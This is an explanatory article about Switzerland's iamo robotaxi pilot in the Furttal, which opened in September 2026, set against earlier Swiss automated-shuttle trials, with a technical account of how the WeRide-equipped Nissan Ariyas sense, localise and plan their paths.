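# Switzerland's first robotaxi service: the iamo pilot in the Furttal

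## What opened in the Furttal on 28 September 2026?

Since Monday 28 September 2026, residents and visitors have been able to order a self-driving car by app in the Furttal, a valley north-west of Zurich whose western end reaches into the canton of Aargau. The app and the pilot project are both called iamo, short for "intelligente automatisierte Mobilität" (intelligent automated mobility). Swiss Transit Lab, an association from Schaffhausen, runs the project with the cantons of Zurich and Aargau and Swiss Federal Railways (SBB). The fleet consists of three electric Nissan Ariyas with a driving system from the Chinese company WeRide. A trained safety driver still sits behind the wheel of each car.

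A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers book for a trip, with or without a safety driver on board. Le News' *Switzerland's first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026) reported that the canton considers iamo the first robotaxi service in Switzerland that is open to the public.

The service opened on Monday, 28 September 2026, the date Netzwoche's *Kanton Zürich testet selbstfahrende Autos im ÖV* (2026) had given three days earlier. The first passenger was a young man from Otelfingen, who rode to Boppelsen and straight back, according to Watson's *Gäste nutzen rege das Angebot von selbstfahrenden Autos im Furttal*. Swissinfo's *Robotaxis*, a test-ride report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, and its French version, *Courses d’essai de robotaxis*, wrongly date the start to October.

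### A trip from stop to stop

Before their first ride, passengers download the iamo app from Apple's or Google's store and register. They then book by entering a location, choosing a destination and confirming, as Watson's *Erstes Robotaxi der Schweiz* describes in its account of a trip to Otelfingen station.

Passengers can travel only between official stops, of which there are just under 100 in Boppelsen, Dänikon, Hüttikon and Otelfingen. This makes the service more like a bus without a fixed route or timetable than a door-to-door taxi. Once the passenger confirms, software from the German company ioki processes the request and sends the route to the car's WeRide system, which does the driving. According to ioki's *Milestone for the iamo pilot project* (2025), ioki is also responsible for pooling, or putting passengers with separate bookings in the same car.

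The cars run daily from 13:00 to 17:00. They take up to three passengers, all in the back, and the front passenger seat stays empty for safety reasons, as the news agency Keystone-SDA reported in Watson's *Hier kannst du ab Montag selbstfahrende Autos nutzen*. Anyone over 12 may ride alone, while younger children need an adult with them. The fare is CHF 4.70 plus 38 centimes per kilometre, and public transport passes are not valid. The organisers originally planned to leave both front seats empty, according to the slides they presented to residents on 15 January 2025, Swiss Transit Lab's *Automatisiertes Fahren im Furttal* (2025).

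The robotaxi drives in ordinary traffic, among lorries, cyclists and children on their way home. SRF's reporter found the ride surprisingly unspectacular. The car drove very cautiously, at times more so than a human would, and braked early wherever the road narrowed. On the opening day, some passengers asked whether they could change their destination during the ride and whether the safety drivers still had to step in. The drivers do still step in now and then. During SRF's ride, a motorist waved the car into a roundabout, but the system did not recognise the gesture and the car kept waiting, so the safety driver took over.

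### Level 4, with someone at the wheel

The Swiss Federal Roads Office (FEDRO, or ASTRA in German) authorises trials of automated vehicles. Its public guide, *Automated driving*, uses the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which has five levels of automation. Lane-departure warnings and distance control are at the bottom of this scale, and FEDRO does not yet count them as automated driving. According to the University of St. Gallen's *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026* (2026), a person using such aids still drives, or at least has to watch the system constantly.

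Three levels matter for robotaxis:

- At Level 3 the car drives itself for a while, but the person in the driver's seat has to stay ready and take over when the system asks. Swiss law allows this only on motorways for now, according to ASTRA's *Ergebnisbericht Vernehmlassung Verordnung automatisiertes Fahren*.
- At Level 4 the vehicle does all the driving within a defined area and under defined conditions, and never needs a human to take over there.
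- Level 5 is the same without the limits, available everywhere and at any time.

A Level 4 vehicle can drive itself only within its operating area, the set of roads and conditions for which it has approval. trend's article *Uber und Autobrains wollen Robotaxis in München testen* gives the example of the area inside Munich's middle ring road, where passengers could sleep or watch films while the car drives. *Automatisiertes Fahren. V*, the federal ordinance on automated driving, requires the system to recognise the weather, the time of day, the light and the type of road as well as the geographic area. A car in the middle of its home valley can therefore be outside its operating area, for instance in weather that its approval does not cover.

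Safety drivers and operators oversee these cars. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and can take over at any moment. An operator supervises and assists automated vehicles from a control centre. Unlike a safety driver, an operator may look after several cars at once, with up to four per operator in the final stage of FEDRO's plan for the Furttal.

A level describes the driving system, so a car built for Level 4 can still carry a safety driver, as the cars in the Furttal do. FEDRO's list of Swiss trials, ASTRA's *Übersicht über abgeschlossene Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (2026), sets a condition for removing the driver. The project must first prove that the cars can safely handle the dynamic driving task without human help, which means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting from moment to moment. Until then,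 Level 4 is the level the cars are designed for, and the trial has to establish whether they have reached it. The episode at the roundabout suggests that the cars could not yet handle at least some everyday situations.

Christine Mauelshagen, who leads the whole project, told Keystone-SDA before the opening that the three Ariyas will keep their safety drivers permanently, because they are prototypes and running them without a driver would take too much effort. The organisers now plan to go driverless with automated minibuses, which are to join the fleet later.

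### Who does what

Swiss Transit Lab carries out the project. It had previously run an automated minibus in Schaffhausen between the station and a development site, at no more than 30 km/h and with a safety driver. In November 2024 the cantonal government awarded it the Furttal contract directly (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Pilotprojekt «automatisiertes Mobilitätsangebot Level 4 Furttal+»*, 2024). The rules allow direct awards, without an open tender, for prototypes and novel services.

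The canton of Zurich and SBB contribute money and sit on a steering body, where they set the detailed goals with Swiss Transit Lab's management. SBB wants to learn how people could get to and from its stations, which is relevant to its core business. The canton wants to learn how to develop and steer transport across a region. Aargau was still considering whether to take part when Zurich made its decision, and joined later.

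The technology companies passengers are most likely to notice are WeRide, which supplies the system that drives the cars, and ioki, which supplies the app and manages the fleet. Their products are separate and have to exchange data on every trip, so the project reserved part of its test phase for testing the link between them.

The bus company Eurobus is to supervise the future minibuses from its control centre, but first needs clearance from FEDRO. *Furttal Automated Mobility Pilot*, a project page of the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility (SAAM), lists other participants, including the cloud provider AWS and Verkehrsbetriebe Glattal (VBG), the public transport company responsible for the area. ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, is following the trial and has sent a survey to some 18,000 people in the Furttal, asking among other things whether they would use automated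 shuttles and what worries they have about them.

### Why this valley

The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich liked the Furttal for how its villages lie in relation to the railway. One suburban line runs through the middle of the valley, but the connections across the valley could be better. Robotaxis could take people to the stations and between villages. The organisers hope to learn whether such cars can fill in where buses and trains reach their limits, in thinly settled areas or in the early morning and late evening. The service currently runs only from one to five in the afternoon, so it cannot test those early and late hours.

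Driving in the valley also gets harder towards the east, which suits a system that is still learning. Otelfingen, Boppelsen and Hüttikon, in the west, are rural and have fairly simple traffic, while Regensdorf, to the east, is a built-up suburb of Zurich. The plan was to start in the west and expand eastwards step by step, and all the municipalities concerned had promised their support. Julian Renninger, SBB's project lead, argues more broadly in blue News' *GO! macht den autonomen Selbstversuch auf Schweizer Strassen* that suburbs are the best setting for automated vehicles, because Swiss city centres are cramped and already have good public transport.

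So far the public can use the service only in the western part of the area. During the tests, cars with safety drivers also drove in Buchs, Dällikon, Regensdorf, Würenlos and Killwangen, according to cash's *Uber plant Robotaxi-Start in Zürich*. Together with the four municipalities now in service, that makes nine. FEDRO lists about 460 stops for the full area, more than four times as many as passengers can choose from today. It puts the road network at 221 kilometres, while Swiss Transit Lab gave about 110 in a February 2026 release, with the same number of stops. The first figure is almost exactly twice the second, so perhaps FEDRO counts each direction separately.

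### How the opening slipped

The canton and SBB announced the project at the end of November 2024, according to ioki's *Perspectives from Julian Renninger (SBB) and Christine Mauelshagen (Swiss Transit Lab)* (2025). The government then planned to start a basic public service in summer 2025 with about six vehicles and expand to around 20 in 2026. By January 2025, Swiss Transit Lab was telling residents that two cars would map the area in spring and that rides would start in autumn with up to four cars. In April, *First Swiss municipality allows self-driving cars* (Ziegler, 2025) still gave autumn as the start date.

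Two cars began using the valley's roads on 18 August 2025, first to record data for a digital map, according to Carter in *2 self-driving taxis take to the streets in Zurich and Aargau*. Immo-invest's *Pilot project for intelligent automated mobility is progressing* (2025) explained that month that training and tests would follow. FEDRO's permit took effect on 5 November 2025. Swissinfo's *Road clear for Swiss self-driving car project* reported that the cars could then drive themselves in traffic, with a safety driver and without passengers, and that the partners expected to open to the public in the first half of 2026.

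In its February release, Swiss Transit Lab said only that the public could ride in 2026. A group of transport and tourism researchers tried out the cars in April, according to TU Wien, but at the end of July blue News still had no opening date to report. Residents had first heard that the service would start in autumn 2025, and the partners had then named the first half of 2026. It opened to passengers roughly a year after the first target and about three months after the end of the second.

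Neither the partners' announcements nor the press reports around the opening give a reason for the delays. The late mapping explains the first postponement well enough, since the cars started recording the roads in mid-August and received their permit in November, too late to carry passengers that autumn. It does not explain why the service also failed to open in the first half of 2026. Mauelshagen said that safety drivers had to intervene often at the beginning, for example to correct the car's position in its lane or to keep it moving smoothly with the traffic, and less often over time. She called this part of the learning process and did not say it caused any delay.

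The public opening came at an earlier stage of testing than planned. When the permit came through, ioki said the opening would follow tests first with and then without a safety driver. FEDRO's list, as of 18 June 2026, had passengers boarding only once operators had replaced the safety drivers, and in July blue News expected the same. In September, passengers boarded with the safety drivers still in their seats. The organisers seem to have given up the driverless start, at least for these cars, in order to open, though they have not put it that way.

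## In what sense is it Switzerland's first?

The canton of Zurich claims that iamo is Switzerland's first robotaxi service open to the public. Watson described it more broadly, as the first chance for passengers in Switzerland to use self-driving cars. However, PostBus, the bus company of Swiss Post, began carrying passengers in automated vehicles on Swiss roads in 2016, and several operators let people order such vehicles on demand years before the iamo app existed. Iamo still has safety drivers at the wheel, so it is not Switzerland's first driverless passenger service either.

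FEDRO's list had twenty trials in June 2026, four of them still running. Of the sixteen completed trials, eleven used small buses, three used delivery or luggage robots, one used a delivery van and one, right at the start, used a car. The telecoms company Swisscom had a permit to test that car in Zurich from late April to the end of 2015, and used it for about 14 days. So a self-driving car had already been on Swiss roads before 2026, though only for a short road test and not as a service.

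### Fixed lines, and some early booking

PostBus began using autonomous vehicles in Sion, the capital of the canton of Valais, where two small shuttles carried 54,000 passengers in and around the town centre from 2016 to 2019, according to the company's *Autonomous driving*. In it, PostBus also describes itself as the first in the world to use autonomous vehicles in public transport. The shuttles kept to set routes in a tightly limited area. According to Swissinfo, mixed traffic, roadworks and unexpected situations regularly caused problems, and an attendant always had to be on board.

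Other operators soon received permits for one or two shuttles each, starting in Marly near Fribourg in 2017. Neuhausen by the Rhine Falls, Meyrin near Geneva and Zug followed in 2018, and Bern in 2019. Some of these trials were more demanding. The shuttles in Neuhausen and Bern had to climb a 15% gradient, and those in Bern also had to cross cobblestones. In a second trial in Marly, the operator ran more services at peak times.

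Neuhausen's line was also Swiss Transit Lab's first project. Tourists filled the shuttle, but it often broke down. *Schlussbericht* (Kaiser, Nägeli and colleagues, 2025), Swiss Transit Lab's final report on its next bus, puts the Neuhausen shuttle's availability at about 80% and reports that the line had to stop running in the cold months. Many of the faults were mechanical and had little to do with automation. The manufacturer, Navya, had designed the whole vehicle from scratch, and Swiss Transit Lab decided that its next vehicle would be a standard production model with the automation added.

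Three of the trials offered rides on demand. Bern's two shuttles did so in the city, and in 2021 two PostBus shuttles did so in Uvrier, a residential district of Sion, connecting the housing with the station, a school, a hotel and a shopping centre. The third trial was in Thônex, where Geneva's public transport company had a permit for three shuttles on a hospital site from June 2020 to November 2023. They had no timetable or marked stops, and their routes depended on where passengers wanted to go. In design, this trial is the closest Swiss forerunner of iamo, and it was more flexible in one respect, since iamo's passengers have to walk to a stop. But the Thônex shuttles stayed on the semi-public roads of the hospital grounds.

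### Zug: nine detours every ten kilometres

The partners in Zug wanted a service close to what the Furttal now has. SBB, the car-sharing cooperative Mobility, the local bus company, a property developer and the city budgeted about CHF 2.7 million for a service that would pick people up anywhere in town, at any time, and combine their trips. SBB's final report on the project, *MyShuttle* (2020), describes in detail how they ended up with a single shuttle on programmed routes.

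The partners first chose a vehicle from the American company Local Motors, but dropped it within months because the company had promised more than it could deliver. They replaced it with the EZ10 from EasyMile in Toulouse. The shuttle found its position by satellite navigation and by laser sensors that picked out fixed points such as the corners of buildings, and its computer steered it along a programmed line to within 1.5 cm. SBB called this line a virtual rail, and the shuttle could not leave it to get round an obstacle. Area-wide service failed because EasyMile's software could not take orders from an outside dispatch system, whereas the cars in the Furttal take theirs from ioki's.

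The shuttle entered public traffic in January 2019 with a top speed of 10 km/h when driving itself. EasyMile raised this to 13 km/h and finally, in August, to 16 km/h, on roads with speed limits of 30 or 50 km/h. Because the shuttle was so slow, the partners kept it off the road at rush hour.

SBB's monthly figures for 2019 add up to 2,142 km, of which the shuttle drove 1,546 km, or 72%, by itself. SBB gives the automated share as 84%. That is also the share of planned shifts that took place (263 of 312), so SBB may have mixed up the two numbers.

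Over the same distance, the safety drivers took the controls 1,924 times to steer round something, about nine times every ten kilometres. The shuttle also made 812 emergency stops on its own, and the drivers triggered another 95. The automated share rose from 36% in August to 95% in December, but the drivers steered round obstacles somewhat more often per kilometre in December than in January. The two months are hard to compare because the shuttle had moved to another route and new building sites had appeared along it. Still, the figures give little sign that the shuttle was getting better at dealing with obstacles.

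Cars caused the most interventions, followed by building sites and pedestrians. Some cars were badly parked, and others overtook the shuttle and cut in close. The system reacted to moving and fixed obstacles in the same way. After some stops, sometimes in the middle of a junction, the safety driver had to reset it before it would start again. EasyMile had mapped the route in winter, so the sensors registered the spring leaves as obstacles until the city cut them back. Heavy rain and snow halted the shuttle for several weeks between January and March.

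The shuttle had no accidents but two close calls. In spring it could not determine its position among the foliage and slowed to 3 km/h, too slow for the slope it was climbing. It switched itself off and rolled backwards, with schoolchildren nearby, until the driver hit the emergency stop. Later in the year it did not brake as it normally would for a wrongly parked lorry, and the driver again had to stop it. Someone had forgotten to switch one of the laser sensors back on after a software update.

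The project ended when the permit expired at the end of 2019, and the partners sold the vehicle. They had concluded that carrying passengers in flowing traffic would require technology that could anticipate what other road users would do. The scheduled bus on the same stretch was much faster, and most people who tried the shuttle used it only once. SBB calculated that each trip would need 9.4 paying passengers to cover its running costs, but the shuttle was allowed to carry only eight.

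### Schaffhausen: a better vehicle with the same weakness

Swiss Transit Lab's Linie 13 opened at the end of April 2023 between Schaffhausen station and the Stahlgiesserei, a new district on the site of an old steel foundry. The vehicle was an electric Toyota Proace minibus with driving technology from the Finnish start-up sensible4. A person could drive it like any other Proace or switch it into automated mode. Swiss specialists call this a dual-mode vehicle, and the Nissans in the Furttal are of the same type.

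The bus ran three times an hour on a two-kilometre route with six stops. Its speed limit was 30 km/h, whereas earlier Swiss shuttles had reached 22 km/h at most. By the end of February 2024 it had covered about 4,700 km and carried some 1,700 passengers, according to Kaiser, Nägeli and Mauelshagen (2024), in *Halbjahresbericht 3*, a half-yearly report to FEDRO. That is fewer than two passengers per hour of service. The bus ran in the middle of the day, when few people were about, and over such a short distance walking was often quicker than waiting.

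The new approach made the equipment more reliable. It was in working order 97% of the time, including in snow, hail and darkness, but that figure does not measure whether the bus could drive without its safety driver. The regional business-promotion agency Greater Zurich Area reported after four months that safety drivers had to intervene during less than 10% of the travel time. This cannot be compared with the Zug figures, which count separate interventions. It may also omit some interventions, because light braking slowed the bus without switching it to manual mode, and drivers routinely did this to keep it from pulling out in front of oncoming cars.

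Like the Zug shuttle, the Toyota ran on a virtual rail. If a van was unloading at the kerb, the bus stopped behind it until the van left or the safety driver steered round it. The bus could get through the roundabout by the station in light traffic, but in heavier traffic the driver had to take over, as SRF's reporter saw in the Furttal three years later. Pedestrian crossings were harder still, because the software stopped the bus for anything large enough in the waiting area, including people only walking past, and for oncoming cars on the crossing. Swiss Transit Lab switched this function off, and the safety driver then had to brake for anyone who wanted to cross.

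Because the bus was slow, drivers behind it overtook, often closely, and the system then treated the overtaking car as an obstacle and braked hard. In September 2023 a car cut in, the bus braked, and the driver behind reacted too late and clipped the bus's bumper. Nobody was hurt, and this was the only safety-relevant incident of the trial.

Swiss Transit Lab aimed to show that the bus could cover its route at Level 4, without the safety driver stepping in. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that it had not, and mainly blamed the insolvency of sensible4 less than two months after the opening. From then on the bus ran on software from early summer 2023, which lacked abilities still in development, such as steering round a parked car. The insolvency explains why the bus stopped improving. It is much less clear that the bus would otherwise have reached Level 4, because EasyMile stayed in business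 and sent updates throughout the Zug trial, and its shuttle still never became able to pass an obstacle.

The insolvency also meant that nobody could train new safety drivers at an affordable price, and by August 2024 their number had fallen from nine to five. Swiss Transit Lab had already cut the service from six days a week to four, and sponsors, above all Toyota, paid for the last months. The bus made its final trip on 14 December 2024, two months before the permit expired, and the local bus company made the route part of an ordinary line.

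The Furttal project drew directly on some of this experience, starting with the choice of technology partner. Christine Mauelshagen, who leads iamo, co-wrote both Linie 13 reports. WeRide was among the Chinese companies that had sent delegations to Schaffhausen to look at the bus.

### Luggage before people

The first vehicle in Swiss public transport to run without a safety driver was a luggage robot that PostBus began testing in the resort of Saas-Fee in December 2021. It followed tourists at walking pace between the bus station and their hotels. Eventually it made the return trip by itself, with one person watching from a distance.

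Delivery vehicles followed. The Swiss company LOXO tested a van in Ebikon near Lucerne from December 2022 to September 2023, at up to 30 km/h, under a plan to remove the attendant in the second phase. Its next trial, in Bern, had a permit from September 2024 to the end of October 2026. There a converted VW ID. Buzz carries goods from a haulier's depot to 14 transfer points over 67 km of city roads, some with heavy and complicated traffic. Under the plan, the safety driver moves to the passenger seat and finally leaves the van. Goods are an easier place to start because there are no passengers to reassure or assist.

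The newest bus on the list has been allowed to run in the old town of Arbon, on Lake Constance, since July 2025. It is much bigger, at about 11.5 tonnes with 20 seats, but it follows a fixed route with nine stops and may drive itself only at speeds up to 30 km/h.

### What is new in the Furttal

Set beside the two best-documented earlier trials, the Furttal service differs mainly in where its vehicles can go and how fast.

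| | Zug, MyShuttle | Schaffhausen, Linie 13 | Furttal, iamo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | one EasyMile shuttle | one converted Toyota Proace | three converted Nissan Ariyas |
| In service | January to December 2019 | April 2023 to December 2024 | since 28 September 2026 |
| Where it goes | six programmed routes | one route of 2 km | between just under 100 stops |
| Top speed in automated mode | 16 km/h | 30 km/h | 80 km/h permitted |
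| Hours | outside rush hour | mainly 10:00 to 14:00 | 13:00 to 17:00 |

The type of vehicle matters less than the word "robotaxi" suggests. The Toyota in Schaffhausen was also a standard production model, and FEDRO lists it in class M1, the European vehicle class that includes ordinary cars, but it followed a fixed route. According to Swissinfo, the main advance in the Furttal is that the cars have a large area to move in and work out each trip from its start and end points. The Thônex shuttles could do this to some extent, but only within the hospital grounds, whereas the Furttal cars do it on public roads across four municipalities, for anyone who downloads the app.

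The other real change is speed. The permit allows the cars to drive at up to 80 km/h, the general limit on Swiss roads outside towns. At that speed they can keep up with traffic, which should prevent much of the hooting and close overtaking that the slow shuttles provoked. The permitted maximum doesn't show how fast the cars usually go.

The canton's claim is correct as worded, because iamo is the first service in Switzerland that lets the public book self-driving cars for trips across an area of ordinary roads. AmiGo, PostBus's robotaxi trial in eastern Switzerland with cars from Baidu's Apollo Go, was also on public roads earlier in 2026, but without passengers. Zurich Airport has shuttles with no driver at all, but they are for staff.

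The Furttal pilot has not yet brought Level 4 vehicles into Swiss passenger transport. Kaiser and colleagues announced in their final report on Linie 13 that it would be the first project to do so, but they also judged that their own bus had not reached Level 4 because its safety drivers still had to intervene. By that standard, the pilot's Nissans have not reached it either.

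## How do the cars drive themselves?

On every iamo trip, booking software from ioki picks the car, the passengers and the order of stops, and a separate WeRide system on board drives the car. WeRide has not published a technical description of the converted Nissan Ariyas used in the Furttal. WeRide's *Products* gives some figures for the company's purpose-built robotaxi, such as more than 20 sensors, but none for the Ariya.

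*WeRide Robobus* (2024), a long feature on WeRide's self-driving minibus in the trade magazine *Uncrewed Systems Technology*, goes into much more detail. In it, a WeRide engineer named Liu explains the system step by step. WeRide carried over much of the minibus's core technology from its robotaxis, so the Ariyas probably work in much the same way, though the number and range of their sensors may differ.

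### From a booking to a route

When a passenger confirms a trip, ioki's software uses current demand and the cars' positions to work out the most efficient route, according to ioki's *Autonomous driving in public transport* (2025). Suppose one car is about to take someone from Otelfingen to Boppelsen when a second person, a few stops away, also asks for Boppelsen. The software can add the second passenger to the same car, but the detour lengthens the first passenger's trip and keeps one of the fleet's three cars busy for longer. Or it can send another car, which leaves fewer free for the next request. ioki has not published how it weighs detours against waiting times in the Furttal.

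Because dispatching and driving are separate jobs, ioki can manage vehicles from different makers on one platform. ioki's *Autonomous Mobility as the Backbone of Public Transit* explains that the platform can also mix vehicles with and without drivers, and on-demand trips with fixed lines. That should help when minibuses join the Ariyas. Watson reported that the organisers had to briefly readjust the app once on the opening day.

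Fixed stops make the work easier for both systems. The organisers can check every stop beforehand for room to pull in and a safe place to get out. Counting each direction separately, 100 stops allow 9,900 possible trips and the 460 planned for the full area allow about 211,000, but only the stops need this check. A door-to-door car would have to find somewhere to stop at any address, perhaps beside a row of parked cars or on a narrow private drive. Fixed stops also bring passengers with similar trips to the same spot, so the software can pool them with fewer detours.

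WeRide's technology does not always need such stops. According to the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), passengers in its robotaxis in China can now freely choose pick-up and drop-off points across the operating area.

### The converted Ariya and its sensors

Each car began as an ordinary Nissan Ariya with European approval. The conversion added sensors, computers and a link to the steering and brakes. It left the steering wheel and pedals in place, so the safety driver can take over with the same controls as in any other car.

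The Ariyas carry several kinds of sensor because each kind can miss things that another detects. The table draws mainly on the list in Swissinfo's report and on *Die Technik für eine sichere Fahrt in die Zukunft* (2018), an explainer from VBZ, Zurich's city transport company.

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | colour and appearance: traffic lights, signs, pedestrians, cyclists | darkness, fog, heavy rain, low sun |
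| Lidar | distance and shape, from reflected laser light | fog and very humid air; cannot read the colour of a traffic light |
| Radar | distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | gives little detail about what an object is |
| Satellite positioning | where the car is | tunnels and other places with a blocked view of the sky |
| Inertial sensors | acceleration and turning | small errors add up over time |

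WeRide fitted the minibus with twelve cameras. One has a narrow field of view and is aimed far ahead, mainly to detect traffic lights. Nine have a wider view and cover the surroundings, and two fisheye cameras cover the area right next to the vehicle. The main lidar units record up to 6.9 million points per second, according to Uncrewed Systems Technology, and the software assembles these into a three-dimensional picture.

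Fog may be harder for the cars to handle than one would expect from their list of sensors. SRF's reporter described radar as the sensor that helps in rain, fog and darkness, but Liu told Uncrewed Systems Technology that WeRide made little use of the minibus's radar and kept it as a last resort in case the forward cameras and lidars both failed. If the Ariyas work the same way, they rely in fog mainly on cameras and lidar, the sensors that fog affects most. WeRide may have given radar a bigger role since 2024.

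Tesla, by contrast, has dropped both lidar and radar. It argues that people drive by sight, so cameras and good software should be enough, and that extra sensors add cost and complexity. WeRide and most other robotaxi companies pay for the extra sensors so that they can check one against another.

### Finding the car's place on the map

Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, which can be more than the width of a lane. Fixed ground stations with known positions can measure this error and send out corrections. WeRide's vehicles in Singapore use ten such stations to determine their position to within centimetres, as the company's local business development director explained in *Geospatial Power! WeRide* (2025), an interview with the Singapore Land Authority.

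Even a corrected signal fails in a tunnel, so the car also compares its surroundings with a detailed map to find its position. To make the map, drivers steered the first two Ariyas by hand while the sensors recorded the surroundings. According to Sauvain in *The iamo automated mobility pilot granted approval by the FEDRO*, the map contains lane widths, kerb heights, lane markings and traffic lights. If the lidar measures a house corner twelve metres to the right and a wall thirty metres ahead, very few places on the map will fit, and a third landmark usually narrows them to one.

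WeRide added this method to the minibus when it had to drive through the tunnel between the company's island headquarters and the mainland in Guangzhou. Satellite positioning and lidar now each produce an estimate of the vehicle's position, and software scores how reliable each estimate is at that moment. A lorry alongside, for instance, may hide most of the landmarks and lower the lidar's score, although the software needs only brief views of them. If both scores are too low, the vehicle follows the lane markings in its camera images at a safe speed until one of the estimates is reliable again, while the inertial sensors help to keep the position estimate steady.

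This fallback lets a vehicle stay in its lane even when it cannot determine its exact position on the map. It is WeRide's main improvement on the Zug shuttle, which lost its position when new leaves grew in spring.

The map also shows the system where to expect traffic lights and kerbs, so the system can treat anything else in the road as a possible obstacle. When roadworks or new markings make the map out of date, the sensors have to correct it. WeRide's *Technology* also describes systems that need little or no map and build one as they drive, but the Furttal project chose to map the whole valley first.

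### From points to a path

After locating the car, the software identifies what is around it. It lays the camera images over the lidar points to determine what each object is and how far away it is, such as a cyclist thirty metres ahead. It compares successive readings to track each object and calculate its speed and direction. It also separates objects that partly hide each other, such as cars in a queue.

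All this takes the minibus about 40 milliseconds. If something large suddenly appears very close, such as a cyclist who falls in front of the vehicle, a shortcut sends a signal to the brakes and steering within 10 milliseconds, without identifying the object. At 80 km/h, the minibus travels about 70 centimetres in the 30 milliseconds this saves.

The software then predicts what other road users will do. WeRide's early software projected other vehicles' movements mainly from their speed, which was not accurate enough. The company then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to infer what a driver intends from how the vehicle has moved so far. A car in the next lane may be about to cut in, overtake or stay where it is. Liu told Uncrewed Systems Technology that the software calculates twelve possible paths for each moving object and scores each path for likelihood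 and danger. Pedestrians can be harder to predict. A child standing at the kerb gives the system hardly any movement to work from, but it still has to predict whether the child will stay there or run into the road.

Using these predictions, the software generates many possible paths for the vehicle and narrows them to the twelve most promising. It scores each for safety, efficiency and comfort, then picks the best. Comfort depends on how hard the vehicle speeds up or slows down and how abruptly that changes. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology, this final choice follows rules written by engineers, while trained models recognise objects. A system that compares many paths can steer round a parked van, unlike the vehicles in Zug and Schaffhausen, which followed virtual rails.

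Smaller computers then turn the chosen path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor, and the process repeats with the next set of readings. If a leaf covers a sensor, the minibus switches to another one, slows down and keeps a greater distance from the vehicle in front. After a serious fault, it pulls over, or stops in its lane if pulling over would be dangerous. If the main computer fails, a backup can take the minibus to a safe place.

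WeRide has since moved towards an end-to-end model, in which a single trained network does most of the processing between the sensor data and the driving decision. This blurs the separate steps and may make it harder for engineers to tell where a mistake arose. WeRide therefore adds a layer of fixed rules and calls the combination a hybrid approach. The steps have not disappeared entirely, since the chip designer Arm still lists perception, prediction, path planning and motion control as tasks of the computer in WeRide's newest robotaxi. WeRide has not disclosed which version of the software runs in the Furttal.

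### Why the sensors need a long range

The car has to survey at least as much road as it needs to stop. Its stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. This calculation assumes that one second passes between an obstacle coming into sensor range and the brakes taking hold, which is generous for a computer. It also assumes firm braking on a dry road, at 6 metres per second squared.

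| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 14 m | 16 m | 30 m |
| 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) | 22 m | 41 m | 63 m |

The speed goes up by 60%, but the stopping distance more than doubles, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The minibus's main lidars reach 200 metres, even for dark objects that reflect only a tenth of the light. S&P Global (2025) gives the same range for WeRide's vehicles in Singapore. An emergency stop from 80 km/h takes about a third of that distance, but passengers do not want an emergency stop at every obstacle. Braking gently from the same speed, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 146 metres, or nearly three quarters of the range. If an oncoming car is also driving at 80 km/h, the two vehicles close a 200-metre gap in four and a half seconds.

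None of this helps where a hedge or a bend blocks the view, so the car has to slow down there, as a careful human driver would.

### What the cars had to learn in the Furttal

Before the Ariyas drove themselves on public roads, the project teams tested them on private ground with cyclists, pedestrians and unexpected obstacles. Once the cars had their permit, they did training drives on the valley's roads at different times of day and in light and heavy traffic, with safety drivers on board and support from a local driving school. Cash reported, citing WeRide, that the drives also covered different kinds of weather. WeRide wanted to make sure the cars fully complied with Swiss traffic law. The partners have not explained in detail what the driving school contributed.

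The cars' basic software comes from WeRide's other markets. The company uses the same algorithm in different vehicles and adjusts it to each vehicle's sensors. By early 2025, WeRide had collected nearly 40 million kilometres of driving data, according to its investor prospectus. It trained the model that predicts other road users' movements on millions of hours of such data. WeRide also simulates rare situations and can deliberately add faults and noise to the simulated sensor readings.

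The cars needed a new map and had to adapt to local traffic rules and habits. ioki wrote in November 2025 that WeRide's technology was learning to apply rules specific to Switzerland and to cope with typical local situations, but gave no examples. WeRide's standard procedure for entering a new country covers software adaptation, vehicle approval, computing infrastructure, training for the staff who supervise the cars remotely, and local operating instructions.

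The cars "learn" through software updates made by engineers, not by themselves as they drive. On the minibus, software masks faces and number plates in the recordings before the safety driver selects useful stretches and uploads them. Engineers replay these and look for the point where the system went wrong. They can then change part of the software and rerun the scene in a simulation, from any moment, to see whether the vehicle would behave better. In this way, recordings from a difficult junction in Otelfingen could lead to an update for every car in the fleet.

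The cantonal government expected most of the technology to carry over to the pilot. It wrote that the project was meant to show how public transport could use the technology commercially, not to test whether it was technically feasible (Kanton Zürich, 2024). But the cars drove with safety drivers for almost eleven months before the public could ride in them.

### The driver who waved

On SRF's test ride, the car did not recognise a driver's wave at a roundabout, an example of the kind of situation the cars still handle poorly. Most of the steps before recognition probably worked. The car was waiting in the right place, so it must have located itself accurately enough, and nothing in the reporter's account suggests that it had failed to detect the other vehicle. In lidar data, a hand behind a windscreen is at best a few points inside the outline of a car. A camera may capture the hand clearly,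 but the software still has to work out that the movement means "after you" and is meant for the robotaxi rather than, say, a pedestrian at the kerb.

Without the gesture, the software had to predict what the other car would do from how it moved. A car that has slowed down or stopped could start again, and the robotaxi would then be in its way. When the software compared its possible paths, driving into the roundabout would have scored badly for safety and waiting would have scored well, so waiting was a reasonable choice given the information it had.

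A human driver who missed the wave might still have understood, because the other car had left a gap and was not using it. After a second or two, most people would take that as an invitation. WeRide trained its software to infer intentions from this kind of behaviour, so the system may have had a second weakness, either in its prediction or in how certain it had to be before moving. Only the car's data could show which, and WeRide has not released them.

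The car has good reason to lean towards waiting, because missing a wave loses it some time, while mistaking some other movement for a wave may lead it to pull out in front of a car that isn't going to stop. People often deal with this uncertainty by edging forward and checking that the other driver stays put, and a robotaxi could in principle do the same.

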